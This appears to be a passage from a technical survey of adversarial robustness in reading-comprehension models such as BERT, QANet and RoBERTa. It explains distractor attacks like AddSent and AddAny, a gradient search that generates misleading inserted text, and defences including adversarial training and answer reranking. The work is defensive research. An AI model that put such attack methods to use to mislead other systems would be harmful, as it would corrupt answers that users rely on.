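Explicit rules have the disadvantage that they depend on this word-by-word processing. The software did not recognise "Doctor Who" as a name, and the procedure did not compare "history" with "historical" because one is a noun and the other an adjective. *An Understanding-Oriented Robust Machine Reading Comprehension Model* (2022) tries to avoid this problem by replacing the word lists with a module for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Such a module can in principle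 compare whole questions, but its judgements are not explicit, so a person cannot check them against a list.

### Whether curing one fault must worsen the other

The losses in the cross-evaluation could be peculiar to Zhou and colleagues' data, but a study of a different form of overstability also found a loss, though a smaller one. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) changed names in the question instead of adding a sentence to the passage. For example, they replaced "the United States" with "Tuvalu" in a question about when the country withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord. The attack succeeded if the large version of BERT gave the same answer with a higher probability than before.

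An attack that searched over many possible replacement names succeeded on 54.7 percent of the questions. Welbl and colleagues then trained BERT not to answer questions whose names had been randomly replaced, which reduced the figure to 18.9 percent. The defence did not depend on memorising the names, because it also reduced the success rate from 51.7 to 20.7 percent on names that never occurred in the altered training questions. It also raised the score on AddSent by 3.7 points and on AddOneSent by 1.6, so training on changed questions helps slightly against added sentences.

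The overall score on SQuAD 2.0 stayed at 76.5, but the score on unanswerable questions rose from 76.0 to 80.7, while the score on answerable ones fell from 77.1 to 72.2. BERT marked more questions as unanswerable, including some that had answers. Training against names found by search, instead of random ones, lowered the score on answerable questions by only 0.7 points but left 28.3 percent of the questions open to attack.

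Welbl and colleagues also trained the base version of BERT on passages that contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single date, and tested it on passages with several. Adding the altered questions to its training raised the score on dates from 58.2 to 65.6 and on numbers from 48.0 to 58.9. More frequent refusals cannot explain these gains, because refusing does not help a model choose the right date from several. The model must have made better use of the rest of the question.

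Defences against oversensitivity can make a model less sensitive to changes that matter. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) studied this in natural language inference and duplicate-question detection. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with random synonym replacements, then attacked them with synonyms, which should not change the model's prediction, and with antonyms, which should. On the inference task, the training reduced the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 36.6 to 10.6 percent but raised that of antonym attacks from 57.5 to 63.3 percent. For RoBERTa, the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 55.9 to 67.2 percent. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the increases are several times the variation between runs.

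Part of the increase may come from how they chose synonyms. They used each word's nearest neighbours in GloVe, where words with opposite meanings are often close together. If some of the supposed synonyms were antonyms, the training directly taught the models to ignore changes of meaning. A list of true synonyms might have produced a smaller side effect.

This side effect does not always occur. Another method of training against synonyms left BERT's vulnerability to antonyms almost unchanged on the inference task and reduced it on the duplicate-question task. When Chen and colleagues inserted or removed negation instead of using antonyms, they found the trade-off on duplicate questions but no significant trade-off on inference.

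They also showed that a model can improve on both kinds of attack if the training contrasts them. For each sentence x, their method creates a version with synonyms, s, and a version with antonyms, a. It then adds the penalty

max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a)),

where d is the distance between the model's internal vectors for two versions, and m is a margin. The penalty disappears only when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least m. On the inference task, this reduced successful antonym attacks on BERT from 57.5 to 34.3 percent and successful synonym attacks from 36.6 to 25.7 percent. Accuracy on ordinary examples did not fall. The protection against synonyms was weaker than with training on synonyms alone, so the balance still had a price.

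This result weakens Zhou and colleagues' argument that a model trained only on examples will struggle to handle both faults. Their training mixture contained both kinds of alteration, but the model did not necessarily see the two versions of a sentence together. Chen and colleagues' method always presents them as a contrast. It still uses WordNet, but only to choose antonyms for training, so the finished model needs no database. Knowledge about words can therefore help a model learn the distinction without permanently constraining its answers. No one has compared the two approaches on the same reading test.

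Newer language models remain sensitive to rewording, though often only slightly on average. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, lowered accuracy from 76.3 to 73.7 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 56.6 to 55.8 percent for GPT-4o. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found drops of 6 to 10 points for two much smaller models on school science questions. Some paraphrases turned right answers into wrong ones and others did the reverse, so the average understates how often an answer changes. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that training on paraphrases can make small models as consistent as much larger ones. Chen and colleagues' results are a reason to test such models on rewordings that change the meaning too, since a model can become more consistent by ignoring differences that matter.

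## Adversarial training without a hand-written attack

Researchers can prepare a model for alterations missing from its training examples by supplying knowledge about words or by finding better examples. Liu and colleagues argue that nobody can list every form misleading text might take, so the examples should come from the model's weaknesses. Their procedure searches for text that misleads the current model, trains the model on it, and searches again.

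### Searching for text that misleads the model

AddAny also searches for misleading words, but it tries them one at a time and needs a new prediction for each. Liu and colleagues use gradients, which show how the model's output would change if the numbers in its input changed slightly. A word can't be changed slightly, so the search adjusts word vectors and converts them to words at the end.

It begins by inserting a block of ten vectors at a random place between two sentences of the passage. Each vector in the block is a weighted average of the vectors of candidate words,

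e = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the vector of candidate j and the weights wⱼ are positive and add up to one. The search leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the weights.

Let pₛ and pₑ be the model's probabilities for the first and last word of the answer. If a and b mark a fake answer in the middle of the block, and a\* and b\* mark the real answer, the search minimises

L = −½ [log pₛ(a) + log pₑ(b)] + ¼ [log pₛ(a\*) + log pₑ(b\*)] + R.

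The first term falls as the model becomes more confident in the fake answer, and the second falls as it becomes less confident in the real one. R depends on how closely the block resembles the question and the sentence containing the answer. Its two weights are set at random to 10 or −10, so some searches favour text that resembles the question and others favour text that does not. The random weights are meant to produce more varied examples than a template that always copies the question. The search stops when L is low enough or after 200 steps.

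Finally, the procedure replaces each vector with its highest-weighted candidate. For example, a vector that is 0.7 "absent" and 0.3 "theory" becomes "absent". For the question about phlogiston, a search against the Baidu language model ERNIE 2.0 produced "something on not absent theory absent nor idea lighter quality". The model then answered "lighter quality".

In each round, the method searches for misleading text for 5 percent of the training examples, adds the results to the training data with the correct answers unchanged, and retrains the model. By a rough calculation, the maximum of five rounds could add as many as 24,000 examples, close to the 21,900 that AddSentDiverse adds.

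The method makes fewer assumptions than a template, but it still assumes that an attack adds text to the passage. It also uses explicit knowledge from WordNet to create the training examples, although the finished model does not use WordNet. To make the search manageable, Liu and colleagues limit the candidates to 200 words, including common words, words with vectors similar to those in the question and answer, and WordNet relatives of words in the question and passage, such as synonyms, antonyms, and broader and narrower terms. They report no version without the WordNet candidates, so it is unknown how much those candidates contribute.

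They did test the method with parts of L removed. The base version of BERT averaged 59.0 over five attacks after ordinary training and 73.0 with the full method. The average was 70.9 without the term for the real answer, 69.7 without R, and 64.1 without the fake-answer term, so most of the benefit comes from text that itself contains a tempting answer.

### Five kinds of added text

Liu and colleagues tested the method on AddSent, AddAny and three attacks of their own:

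- AddAnyExtend works like AddAny but chooses from a larger vocabulary, which includes words from the passage as well as the question.
- AddAnsCtx repeats the answer sentence without the answer.
- AddNegAns changes the answer sentence and negates it. Their example turns "I like this book" into "I do not like this movie".

The table gives F1 scores for the large version of BERT after four kinds of training.

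| Training data | Clean | AddSent | AddAny | AddAnyExtend | AddAnsCtx | AddNegAns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD alone | 90.6 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 64.1 | 81.1 | 80.1 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 90.4 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 70.5 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| With generated examples | 90.4 | 63.1 | 88.3 | 76.6 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| With both | 90.1 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 75.7 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

AddSentDiverse raises the AddSent score by 26 points but the AddAnsCtx score by only about one, which supports the claim that a defence built around one template does little against some other forms of added text. The generated examples, by contrast, raise the AddAny score by almost 28 points but the AddSent score by only 2.9. AddSent is the attack that most needs a defence, because its sentences are grammatical and mislead many different systems.

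Training on AddSentDiverse also protects BERT against AddAny almost as well as training on the generated examples does, even though AddSentDiverse's distractors are statements and AddAny's are gibberish. Both attacks rely heavily on words from the question, which may be enough for the training to carry over.

### Where the generated examples help

Liu and colleagues base their claim of greater generality on the last three attacks, which they describe as not modelled on the question. Across these attacks and four models (QANet, BERT base, BERT large and ERNIE 2.0), training on AddSentDiverse raises the score by an average of 1.7 points, and training on the generated examples raises it by 4.7. The results are less favourable when the attacks are considered separately. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

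| Attack | Gain from AddSentDiverse | Gain from generated examples |
|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 26.6 | 4.4 |
| AddAny | 21.3 | 24.9 |
| AddAnyExtend | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| AddAnsCtx | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| AddNegAns | 0.2 | 2.0 |

About three quarters of the three-point advantage comes from AddAnyExtend. This new attack still uses question words, and its distractors resemble the generated examples more than any grammatical distractor does, since they too are ungrammatical strings of common words and words connected with the passage. On AddAnsCtx, where the models start about nine points below their clean scores, neither kind of training recovers even one point on average. For BERT-large, training on AddSentDiverse beats training on the generated examples by less than a point on both AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns.

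The AddAny results also need care, because Liu and colleagues seem to have used a fixed set of strings found against older systems. In 2017, Jia and Liang ran a new search against each system and reduced the scores of their two main targets to below 8, whereas BERT-large scores 60.4 with no defence. A new search against each retrained model would be a harder test. The training offers some evidence of how the models would do, because the lowest L that the search could reach rose from round to round, which suggests that misleading text became harder to find. The average score under attack stopped improving much after four or five rounds.

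### Whether the search is necessary

Training on random ten-word strings would have been a useful control. If these worked as well as the generated examples, the benefit would come from seeing gibberish in passages rather than from the search. The drop from 73.0 to 64.1 without the fake-answer term suggests that the content of the strings matters, but it does not replace this control.

Welbl and colleagues compared random examples with ones found by search in their defence against changed names in questions. Random names gave better protection on both SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles. On NewsQA, the attack's success rate fell from 37.3 percent to 20.8 percent with random names and to 29.1 percent with names found by search. Welbl and colleagues suspect that the model fitted the search's examples too closely.

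This shows that examples chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses are not always the best ones for correcting those weaknesses. It does not show that random strings would beat Liu and colleagues' generated examples. There are far more ways to write ten words than to replace a name, so most random strings may not mislead the model, and training on them may help little.

### QANet and the combined training

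QANet, the only one of the four models without a pre-trained language model, responds differently to AddSentDiverse. Its AddSent score rises from 48.0 to 73.4, but every other score falls.

| QANet's training data | Clean | AddSent | AddAny | AddAnyExtend | AddAnsCtx | AddNegAns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD alone | 83.3 | 48.0 | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 80.7 | 73.4 | 54.3 | 61.2 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
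| With generated examples | 82.1 | 49.2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| With both | 80.8 | 72.2 | 61.9 | 63.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 |

Much of the loss is a general decline in accuracy. The score falls by 2.6 points on clean data, 3.6 on AddAnsCtx and 4.1 on AddNegAns, so the gaps between clean and attacked scores widen by only 1.0 and 1.5 points. The AddAny result is more surprising, since the same training raises BERT-large's score by 27 points there but lowers QANet's by half a point. Liu and colleagues attribute QANet's limited gains to its simpler design. BERT-large's pre-training on a large amount of ordinary text may also help it apply what it learns from grammatical distractors to gibberish.

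*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) suggests that training on any adversarial dataset should usually make a model more robust. BERT and ERNIE mostly fit that expectation, but a defence can make a weaker model, such as QANet, worse at resisting other attacks.

All four models get their highest average score over the five attacks when trained on both AddSentDiverse and the generated examples. Compared with AddSentDiverse alone, adding the generated examples raises the average by 1.9 points for QANet, 3.7 for BERT-base, 2.3 for BERT-large and 1.4 for ERNIE. For BERT-large, the combination raises the AddAnsCtx score by 3.2 points, more than the sum of the separate gains of 1.1 and 0.5. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the overall pattern suggests that the models learn partly different things from the two sets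 of examples. A designer who knows one likely attack therefore has good reason to keep training on examples from its template and add generated examples for other forms of text.

### Shifting word vectors without adding text

Liu and colleagues use vectors only to produce words. The other kind of adversarial training trains the model on the shifted vectors themselves. Yang, Cui and colleagues studied this kind with BERT-large in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*.

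Let x be all the word vectors of an input, ℓ(x) the model's error on it, and g the gradient of that error. For a small shift r,

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g · r.

Among all shifts of length ε, the one that increases the error most points in the direction of g, so the method uses

r = ε g / ‖g‖.

It then trains the model to give the correct answer on both x and x + r. In these experiments, the shift is 1 percent of the length of the whole input vector.

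A variant called virtual adversarial training does not require the correct answer. It searches for the shift that most changes the model's own probabilities, then trains the model to keep them stable. Yang and colleagues could therefore use the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 as extra training material without treating them as answerable. Combining the two methods raised BERT's clean score from 91.4 to 92.4, its AddSent score from 61.0 to 63.5 and its AddOneSent score from 71.1 to 72.5.

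The small gain on distractors is unsurprising, because teaching a model to keep its answer when its input changes slightly addresses oversensitivity, whereas AddSent exploits overstability.

Yang and colleagues found a different benefit, for passages and questions with rare words. They divided the SQuAD 2.0 questions into five groups by the share of rare words in the text. Averaged over three training runs, vector training raised the score by 0.9 points in the group with the smallest share and by 2.2 points in the group with the largest. They suggest that the training improves the vectors of words the model has seldom seen.

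### Robustness gap and absolute score

BERT with vector training scores 3.4 points higher on AddSent than KAR, Wang and Jiang's WordNet-based reader. But Yang and colleagues conclude that their vector training does not defend against distractors, and point out that KAR has the smallest robustness gap.

They calculate KAR's gap by subtracting its AddSent score from its score on SQuAD's hidden test set, 83.5, but for BERT they use the development set score. AddSent takes its questions from the development set, so the following comparison corrects KAR's gap by using its score on that set, 84.9.

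| System | Clean | AddSent | Gap on AddSent | AddOneSent | Gap on AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAR | 84.9 | 60.1 | 24.8 | 72.3 | 12.6 |
| BERT | 91.4 | 61.0 | 30.4 | 71.1 | 20.3 |
| BERT with vector training | 92.4 | 63.5 | 28.9 | 72.5 | 19.9 |

KAR still has the smallest gap on both attacks. The two measures rank the systems differently because BERT's clean score is 6.5 points higher than KAR's, but its lead under AddSent is less than one point. The absolute score is the relevant measure for choosing a system to use on passages that may contain distractors. The gap measures how much a distractor lowers a particular system's score, but it can also be small because the system does poorly on ordinary passages, and it would be zero for a system that answered every question wrongly.

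One way to adjust for KAR's lower clean score is to divide each model's score under attack by its clean score. On AddSent, KAR keeps 71 percent of its clean score, BERT 67 percent, and BERT with vector training 69 percent. On AddOneSent, the figures are 85, 78 and 78 percent, respectively. KAR therefore still looks more robust after the adjustment.

But this adjustment is not conclusive either, because the systems answer different questions correctly. Suppose KAR and BERT did equally well under AddSent on every question that KAR could answer without a distractor. BERT's extra correct answers would probably be on harder questions, where a distractor might easily mislead it. If BERT kept only 0.9 of those 6.5 points under AddSent, the scores would match the table exactly, and BERT would have the larger gap without being less robust on any question that KAR could answer. Comparing the systems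 only on questions that both answer correctly in the original passage would distinguish between these explanations, but Yang and colleagues give only the overall scores.

Their results for vector training are similarly hard to judge. The training reduces BERT's gap on AddSent by 1.5 points, a small apparent gain in robustness, but they attribute most of the improvement under attack to better reading in general. They base this on how much of the distance to a perfect score the training closes, which is 13 percent on clean passages but only 6 percent on AddSent and 5 percent on AddOneSent.

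The comparison is also weak evidence about knowledge as a defence, because KAR and BERT differ in much more than their use of WordNet. When Wang and Jiang replaced KAR's knowledge-aided attention with ordinary attention, its AddSent gap rose to 28.4, still smaller than BERT's.

### Larger gains with other models

In 2021 the same group obtained better results with the base version of RoBERTa. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* reports scores averaged over four training runs. Ordinary vector training raised AddSent from 59.7 to 63.2 and AddOneSent from 68.8 to 72.6, and a new version raised them to 64.7 and 73.6. The paper's text gives the ordinary method's gain as about five points, but by the scores only the new version gains that much.

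The ordinary method shifts each occurrence of a word separately. The new method applies one shift to all occurrences of a word in the passage and a different shift to all its occurrences in the question. If "rock" appears three times in the passage and once in the question, the three passage vectors get the same shift and the question vector gets another. The separate shifts may explain the better results on distractors, because the word no longer has exactly the same vector in the question and the passage, so exact matching becomes less useful to the model. The experiments do not test this explanation.

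The new method reduces the gap between RoBERTa's clean and AddSent scores from 31.8 to 27.6 points and raises the clean score from 91.5 to 92.3. The AddSent score therefore rises more than the clean score, though the gap remains larger than KAR's.

*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that shifting vectors during pre-training can also help. The team, at Microsoft, pre-trained the base version of BERT on Wikipedia, using shifted vectors in the second half. After ordinary training on SQuAD, the model scored 60.4 on AddSent, compared with 54.0 for one pre-trained in the usual way. Because the shifted vectors made pre-training slower, the team also pre-trained a third model in the usual way for about the same total time. It scored 56.2, so about a third of the 6.4-point gain could have come from longer training.

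They then continued the pre-training of RoBERTa-large with the same method. The published exact-match and F1 columns seem to be swapped, because the exact-match scores are higher than the F1 scores, which is impossible. If so, F1 on AddSent rose from 72.3 to 75.5.

All these gains are much smaller than the 26 points that BERT-large gained from AddSentDiverse. However, the vector methods used no distractors in training and improved the clean scores, whereas distractor training usually lowers them. The vector methods are more a way to train a stronger reader than a replacement for distractors.

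### Training on questions without answers

Unanswerable questions are another source of training examples that does not depend on the attack. To recognise one, a model must detect how the question differs from the most similar sentence in the passage, and it must do the same to reject a distractor.

Tran and colleagues compared models trained on the two versions of SQuAD, using distractors made in a similar way to AddOneSent's. None of the training passages had an added sentence, so the comparison tests whether this experience carries over. RoBERTa and SpanBERT show the same pattern as BERT.

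| F1 with a distractor | Original SQuAD | SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0, not allowed to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Training on unanswerable questions lowers the models' scores under attack by 9 to 13 points if they can refuse to answer, but raises those scores by 5 to 7 points if they must answer. Models that must answer have nearly the same clean scores as models with the original training, so the extra questions in SQuAD 2.0 did not simply make the models more accurate.

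Tran and colleagues call this hidden robustness, because when the model refuses to answer, its second choice is often correct. On the questions BERT had answered correctly but refused once the distractor appeared, its second choice scored 42.5, compared with 46.1 for the copy trained on the original SQuAD. Removing the option to refuse therefore recovers many lost answers on these questions but gives BERT no advantage over that copy. This suggests that BERT's overall lead comes mainly from the other questions, where the distractor misled it less often.

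The protection also carries over to four of the five other datasets tested, where the score under attack, averaged over the three models, rises by 2.9 to 5.2 points. On the fifth, HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from more than one place, the average falls from 46.1 to 43.2. This is because SpanBERT drops from 46.4 to 32.3, while BERT and RoBERTa improve. SpanBERT's score on unaltered HotpotQA passages also falls by 14 points, so this looks more like a general failure on that dataset than a particular weakness to distractors.

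Preventing refusals is practical only when every question is known to have an answer. A system that searches documents often has no such guarantee, so its designers would have to choose between wrong refusals and wrong answers.

Welbl and colleagues trained BERT-large on questions with randomly replaced names and got a similar gain. The published paper reports that the model's AddSent F1 rose 4.3 points, from 66.0 to 70.3, slightly more than the 3.7 given earlier. On AddOneSent, exact match rose by only 0.1 points, so the model was hardly more likely to return the complete answer.

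### Training on a mixture of attacks

If no single attack prepares a model for all the others, a designer could train on many at once. Maharana and Bansal did this with RoBERTa. They added one altered copy of each SQuAD 2.0 training example, choosing at random from six kinds of alteration. Four of these add distractors, and the other two paraphrase either the question or the answer sentence.

| Alteration in the test | SQuAD 2.0 alone | With the equal mixture |
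|---|---|---|
| None | 81.17 | 78.83 |
| One distractor | 65.50 | 68.00 |
| Two distractors | 45.31 | 79.44 |
| Distractor that contains the real answer | 68.91 | 80.16 |
| Answer sentence removed, distractor added | 77.75 | 91.41 |
| Question paraphrased | 43.67 | 60.91 |
| Answer sentence paraphrased | 71.97 | 76.42 |

The mixture raises the score on every alteration. Training on AddSentDiverse alone had lowered the score to 70.91 when the answer sentence was missing, but with examples of that case in the mixture, the score rises to 91.41. The gain on paraphrased questions is also much larger than the 1.6 points from AddSentDiverse alone. Puzzlingly, the trained model does much better with two distractors than with one. Maharana and Bansal find the same pattern in their later tests but do not explain it.

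Some of the altered examples are faulty. A person chose the right answer for 85.6 percent of a sample of 96, so a perfect score may not be possible. Training on faulty examples may also contribute to the 2.3-point loss on clean passages, though Maharana and Bansal attribute this loss to mixing the alterations in equal proportions.

They therefore searched for better proportions. The procedure chooses how often to use each alteration or combination, trains a model on the result, and uses the model's score on a development set to choose the next proportions. One version uses reinforcement learning and took more than 1,000 training runs. A second builds a statistical estimate of which proportions will work well, and needed about 100. On clean SQuAD 2.0 questions, the models scored 81.63 and 81.71, slightly above the 81.17 from ordinary training, so adversarial training does not have to reduce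 accuracy.

The second method also helped on other datasets. For a model trained on SQuAD 2.0, it raised the test score on NewsQA from 44.95 to 48.95 and on TriviaQA from 36.01 to 40.99. Equal proportions gave 46.30 and 37.83. However, the search used development questions from the target dataset to choose the proportions, so the method requires some examples of the kind of text the model will be used on.

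Most of this evidence concerns attacks that were in the training mixture, but the NewsQA model offers a partial test on one that may not have been. The search gave paraphrased questions on their own a probability of zero for this model, but it still scored 54.65 on them, 11 points higher than after ordinary training. The model trained for TriviaQA, which often used such questions, scored 60.39. The search could also combine paraphrased questions with distractors, so the NewsQA model may still have seen some. If it did not, the result would suggest that training on a varied mixture generalises to new alterations much better than training on AddSentDiverse alone.

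### Adding more distractors of the same kind

Making a single attack more severe gives less consistent results. In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) used the language model GPT-3.5 to write five distractors for each SQuAD question, then trained separate copies of ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model, with zero to five of them at the end of each passage.

The ELECTRA copy trained with one distractor at the end scored 84.2 when the test also had one at the end, 34.4 with two at the end, and 24.1 with one at the beginning. Maharana and Bansal's RoBERTa was also trained with one distractor per altered passage, but scored 76.52 with two. Besides being different models, the two were trained with different distractor placement, which was random for RoBERTa and fixed for ELECTRA. Fixed placement may teach a model to discount only the last sentence, so that a second distractor just before that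 sentence can still mislead the model.

Copies trained with four or five distractors did much better. They scored above 75 with zero to five distractors at the end and above 70 with two to five at the beginning, but below 40 with only one at the beginning. Marcus could not explain why one distractor did more harm than five.

These copies may have learned two separate shortcuts. One is to recognise a group of distractors written for the same question by their resemblance to one another, wherever the group appears. The other is to recognise a single distractor at the end of the passage by its position. Neither shortcut works on a single distractor at the beginning. Testing the copies with several unrelated distractors, or with the group scattered through the passage, would show whether this explanation is right.

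*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) nevertheless found that training on artificial alterations improved several models' handling of naturally occurring changes to the text. How much it helped depended on the model's size and design.

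## Matching names and sentence structure, and what the test measures

Zhou and colleagues' constraints require two databases, software that pairs up words, and weights learned in training. Majumder and colleagues showed that a much simpler rule also works well against AddSent. Their Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System (MAARS) ranks answers higher when they come from sentences that share names with the question. It uses no word relations or adversarial training. Its success raises doubts about the test, because a system might do well on AddSent mainly by detecting that a name has changed.

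### Counting shared names

MAARS works with any reader that assigns probabilities to possible answers, and the reader needs no retraining. It takes the ten most probable answers and finds the sentence that contains each one. Separate software then marks the named entities, such as people, places and events, in those sentences and in the question. If N(x) is the set of words that occur inside names in the text x, a sentence s gets the score

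|N(s) ∩ N(q)|,

which is the number of name words it shares with the question q. MAARS returns the answer whose sentence has the highest score. If two answers tie, it keeps the reader's original order.

In an example from Jia and Liang, the question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" The passage says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The distractor, "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", caused the ensemble version of BiDAF to answer "Jeff Dean".

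The question's name words are "Super", "Bowl" and "XXXIII". Elway's sentence contains all three and the distractor contains only "Bowl", so MAARS chooses "John Elway", however confident the reader was in "Jeff Dean". MAARS doesn't count the ages, because a plain number is not a name. It also doesn't detect that "Champ" conflicts with "Super", so the distractor loses only because another sentence matches more of the name words.

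### Gains under attack and losses on clean passages

The table gives F1 scores for the base version of BERT and for BiDAF. The scores under attack cover only the 787 altered passages.

| Reader | Clean | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.4 | 40.9 | 54.6 |
| BERT with MAARS | 80.2 | 61.2 | 71.3 |
| BiDAF | 72.4 | 21.4 | not reported |
| BiDAF with MAARS | 72.3 | 45.4 | 46.1 |

MAARS adds 20 points to BERT's AddSent score and 24 to BiDAF's. QAInfoMax, a more complex defence that changes how BERT trains, added only 0.9 points in the same test. Converted to cover all 1,000 questions, the AddSent score of BERT with MAARS would be about 65. That is higher than KAR's 60.1, though KAR uses an older kind of network. It is well below the 76.95 that Wang and Bansal's system reached after training on AddSentDiverse.

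BERT pays for this with 9.2 points on clean passages. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common distractors are. If a share p of the passages contains an AddSent distractor, MAARS raises the average score only when

20.3p > 9.2(1 − p),

which means when p is above 31 percent. Few collections of ordinary text would come near that.

Adding MAARS barely lowers BiDAF's score on clean passages. Majumder and colleagues suggest that BiDAF already relies more than BERT on matching words, so its answers agree more often with the name count. BERT can find an answer in a sentence that repeats none of the question's names, but MAARS then replaces that answer if another candidate's sentence repeats one.

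This happens with a question about how long the fighting lasted in the Seven Years' War. The passage says the fighting in North America was largely over in six years, but MAARS takes its answer from a different sentence that names the war. A sentence that refers to the war as "it" would have the same disadvantage.

The other two kinds of failure that Majumder and colleagues describe occur within a single sentence. When asked how an attempt to set up a Scottish Assembly went in 1979, the system answered "Scottish devolution referendum" instead of "failed". It also could not pick out a church's United States membership from a sentence that gave the worldwide and overseas totals as well. The name count gives every answer in a sentence the same score, so it cannot cause or correct these mistakes.

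### Reranking without a rule about names

Jin and Wang (2022), in *Using calibrator to improve robustness in Machine Reading Comprehension*, also rerank a reader's ten highest-ranked answers, but they learn how to do it from data. Their reader was RoBERTa-large, trained on SQuAD 2.0. For almost 90 percent of the questions it answered badly, a better answer was among the ten, usually near the top.

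Their reranker is a set of decision trees that receives the length and probability of each answer and the reader's internal vectors, but no information about names. When trained only on clean questions, it raised the score on passages with several distractors from 54.1 to 54.6. Adding 2,000 such passages to its training raised that score to 67.8, while the score on clean questions stayed at 87.4.

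Reranking therefore helps little on its own. It needs either a rule that separates distractors from answers, as in MAARS, or examples to learn one from. Training on examples does not lower scores on clean passages, but it brings back the problem of unseen attacks. A reranker trained on 1,000 examples of each of four alterations and 1,000 questions from another dataset gained 11.2 points on distractors but only 1.0 on passages with the answer sentence removed.

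### Matching phrases

In the question *What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?*, the verb and its object matter as well as the name. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Reading Comprehension Models by Leveraging Syntax Prior*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2019) check every phrase of the question against a sentence that may contain the answer. Their Syntactic Leveraging Network begins with semantic role labelling, in which software identifies each verb and the phrases that describe who did what to whom, when and where. For each phrase in the question, the network finds the most similar run of words in the sentence. It then combines these matches into a probability that the sentence contains the answer.

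The final score of an answer is

p(start) × p(end) × p(sentence)^0.25,

where the first two factors come from an ordinary reader. On AddSent, this raised BiDAF from 34.2 to 36.4 and Mnemonic Reader from 44.7 to 46.7, with almost no change on clean passages. When Majumder and colleagues tested the network on the altered passages alone, it raised BiDAF from 21.4 to 22.8, compared with 45.4 for MAARS.

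The exponent of 0.25 may be one reason for the small gain, because it weakens the network's effect on the choice of answer. Suppose the network gives the correct sentence a probability of 0.9 and the distractor 0.3. The ratio is 3, but its fourth root is 1.32, so the system still chooses the distractor's answer if the reader gave it 1.4 times the probability of the correct one. In MAARS, by contrast, the name count can override the reader completely. Wu and colleagues report no exponent other than 0.25.

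The training data may be another reason. The network learned to tell answer sentences from random sentences in the same passage. Most of those random sentences share little with the question, so the network could do well without learning to match names exactly. It also represents words with the kind of GloVe vectors that AddSent uses to pick replacement names, so the attack tends to choose the changes that the network is least likely to detect.

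A second result suggests that finding answer sentences in ordinary text and rejecting distractors are partly different skills. A network that did not divide the question into phrases ranked the answer sentence first 86.2 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for the Syntactic Leveraging Network. But on AddSent it helped less than the Syntactic Leveraging Network did. With its help, BiDAF scored 35.4 and Mnemonic Reader scored 46.0.

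### Aligning every part of the question

Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, use the matching itself to produce the answer. They also use semantic role labelling, but they turn both the question and the passage into graphs. The verbs and their phrases are nodes, and lines join each verb to its phrases. Unlike MAARS, their method also links phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "Super Bowl 50" and "the game", so a match can cross from one sentence to another.

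The system assigns each question node to one node in the passage. If q₁ to qₘ are BERT's vectors for the question nodes, and c(i) is the vector of the passage node assigned to the i-th of them, the alignment scores

Σᵢ qᵢ · c(i).

Neighbouring question nodes must match passage nodes at most three steps apart, so the system can't take the name from one part of the passage and the answer from an unrelated part. There are too many possible alignments to try them all, so a search builds them node by node and keeps the twenty best at each stage. The node that contains the question word, such as "what day", should match the answer. An ordinary BERT reader then extracts the exact words from the sentence containing that match.

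SQuAD has no labels showing which parts of a question correspond to which parts of a passage, so Chen and Durrett generated these alignments automatically. They fixed the question word to the known answer and matched the other nodes by shared words. In training, the correct alignment has to outscore each alternative by a margin equal to the number of nodes the two place differently. The system trains only on ordinary SQuAD questions, so it does not see AddSent's attacks during training.

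To answer "Jeff Dean" in the earlier example, the system would have to match "Super Bowl XXXIII" with "Champ Bowl XXXIV". It can still do this, but the poor match lowers the total score, and a person can see the mismatch in the output.

The table covers only questions that contain a question word and that the role-labelling software could analyse. The scores under attack were measured on altered passages.

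| System | Clean | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.8 | 39.2 | 52.6 |
| Alignment, each node matched separately | 85.2 | 46.8 | 59.6 |
| Full alignment | 84.5 | 50.5 | 62.8 |

The full system gains 11.3 points on AddSent. Matching each node on its own provides two thirds of this gain. Requiring the matches to fit together adds the other 3.7 points but slightly lowers the clean score.

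Chen and Durrett's system falls back on BERT for questions that the software cannot analyse. With those questions included, it scores 47.1 on AddSent and 60.1 on AddOneSent. BERT with MAARS scores 61.2 and 71.3 on the same attacks, from nearly the same starting point. Chen and Durrett's system keeps more of the clean score (84.7 against 80.2), but counting shared names protects much better against these distractors.

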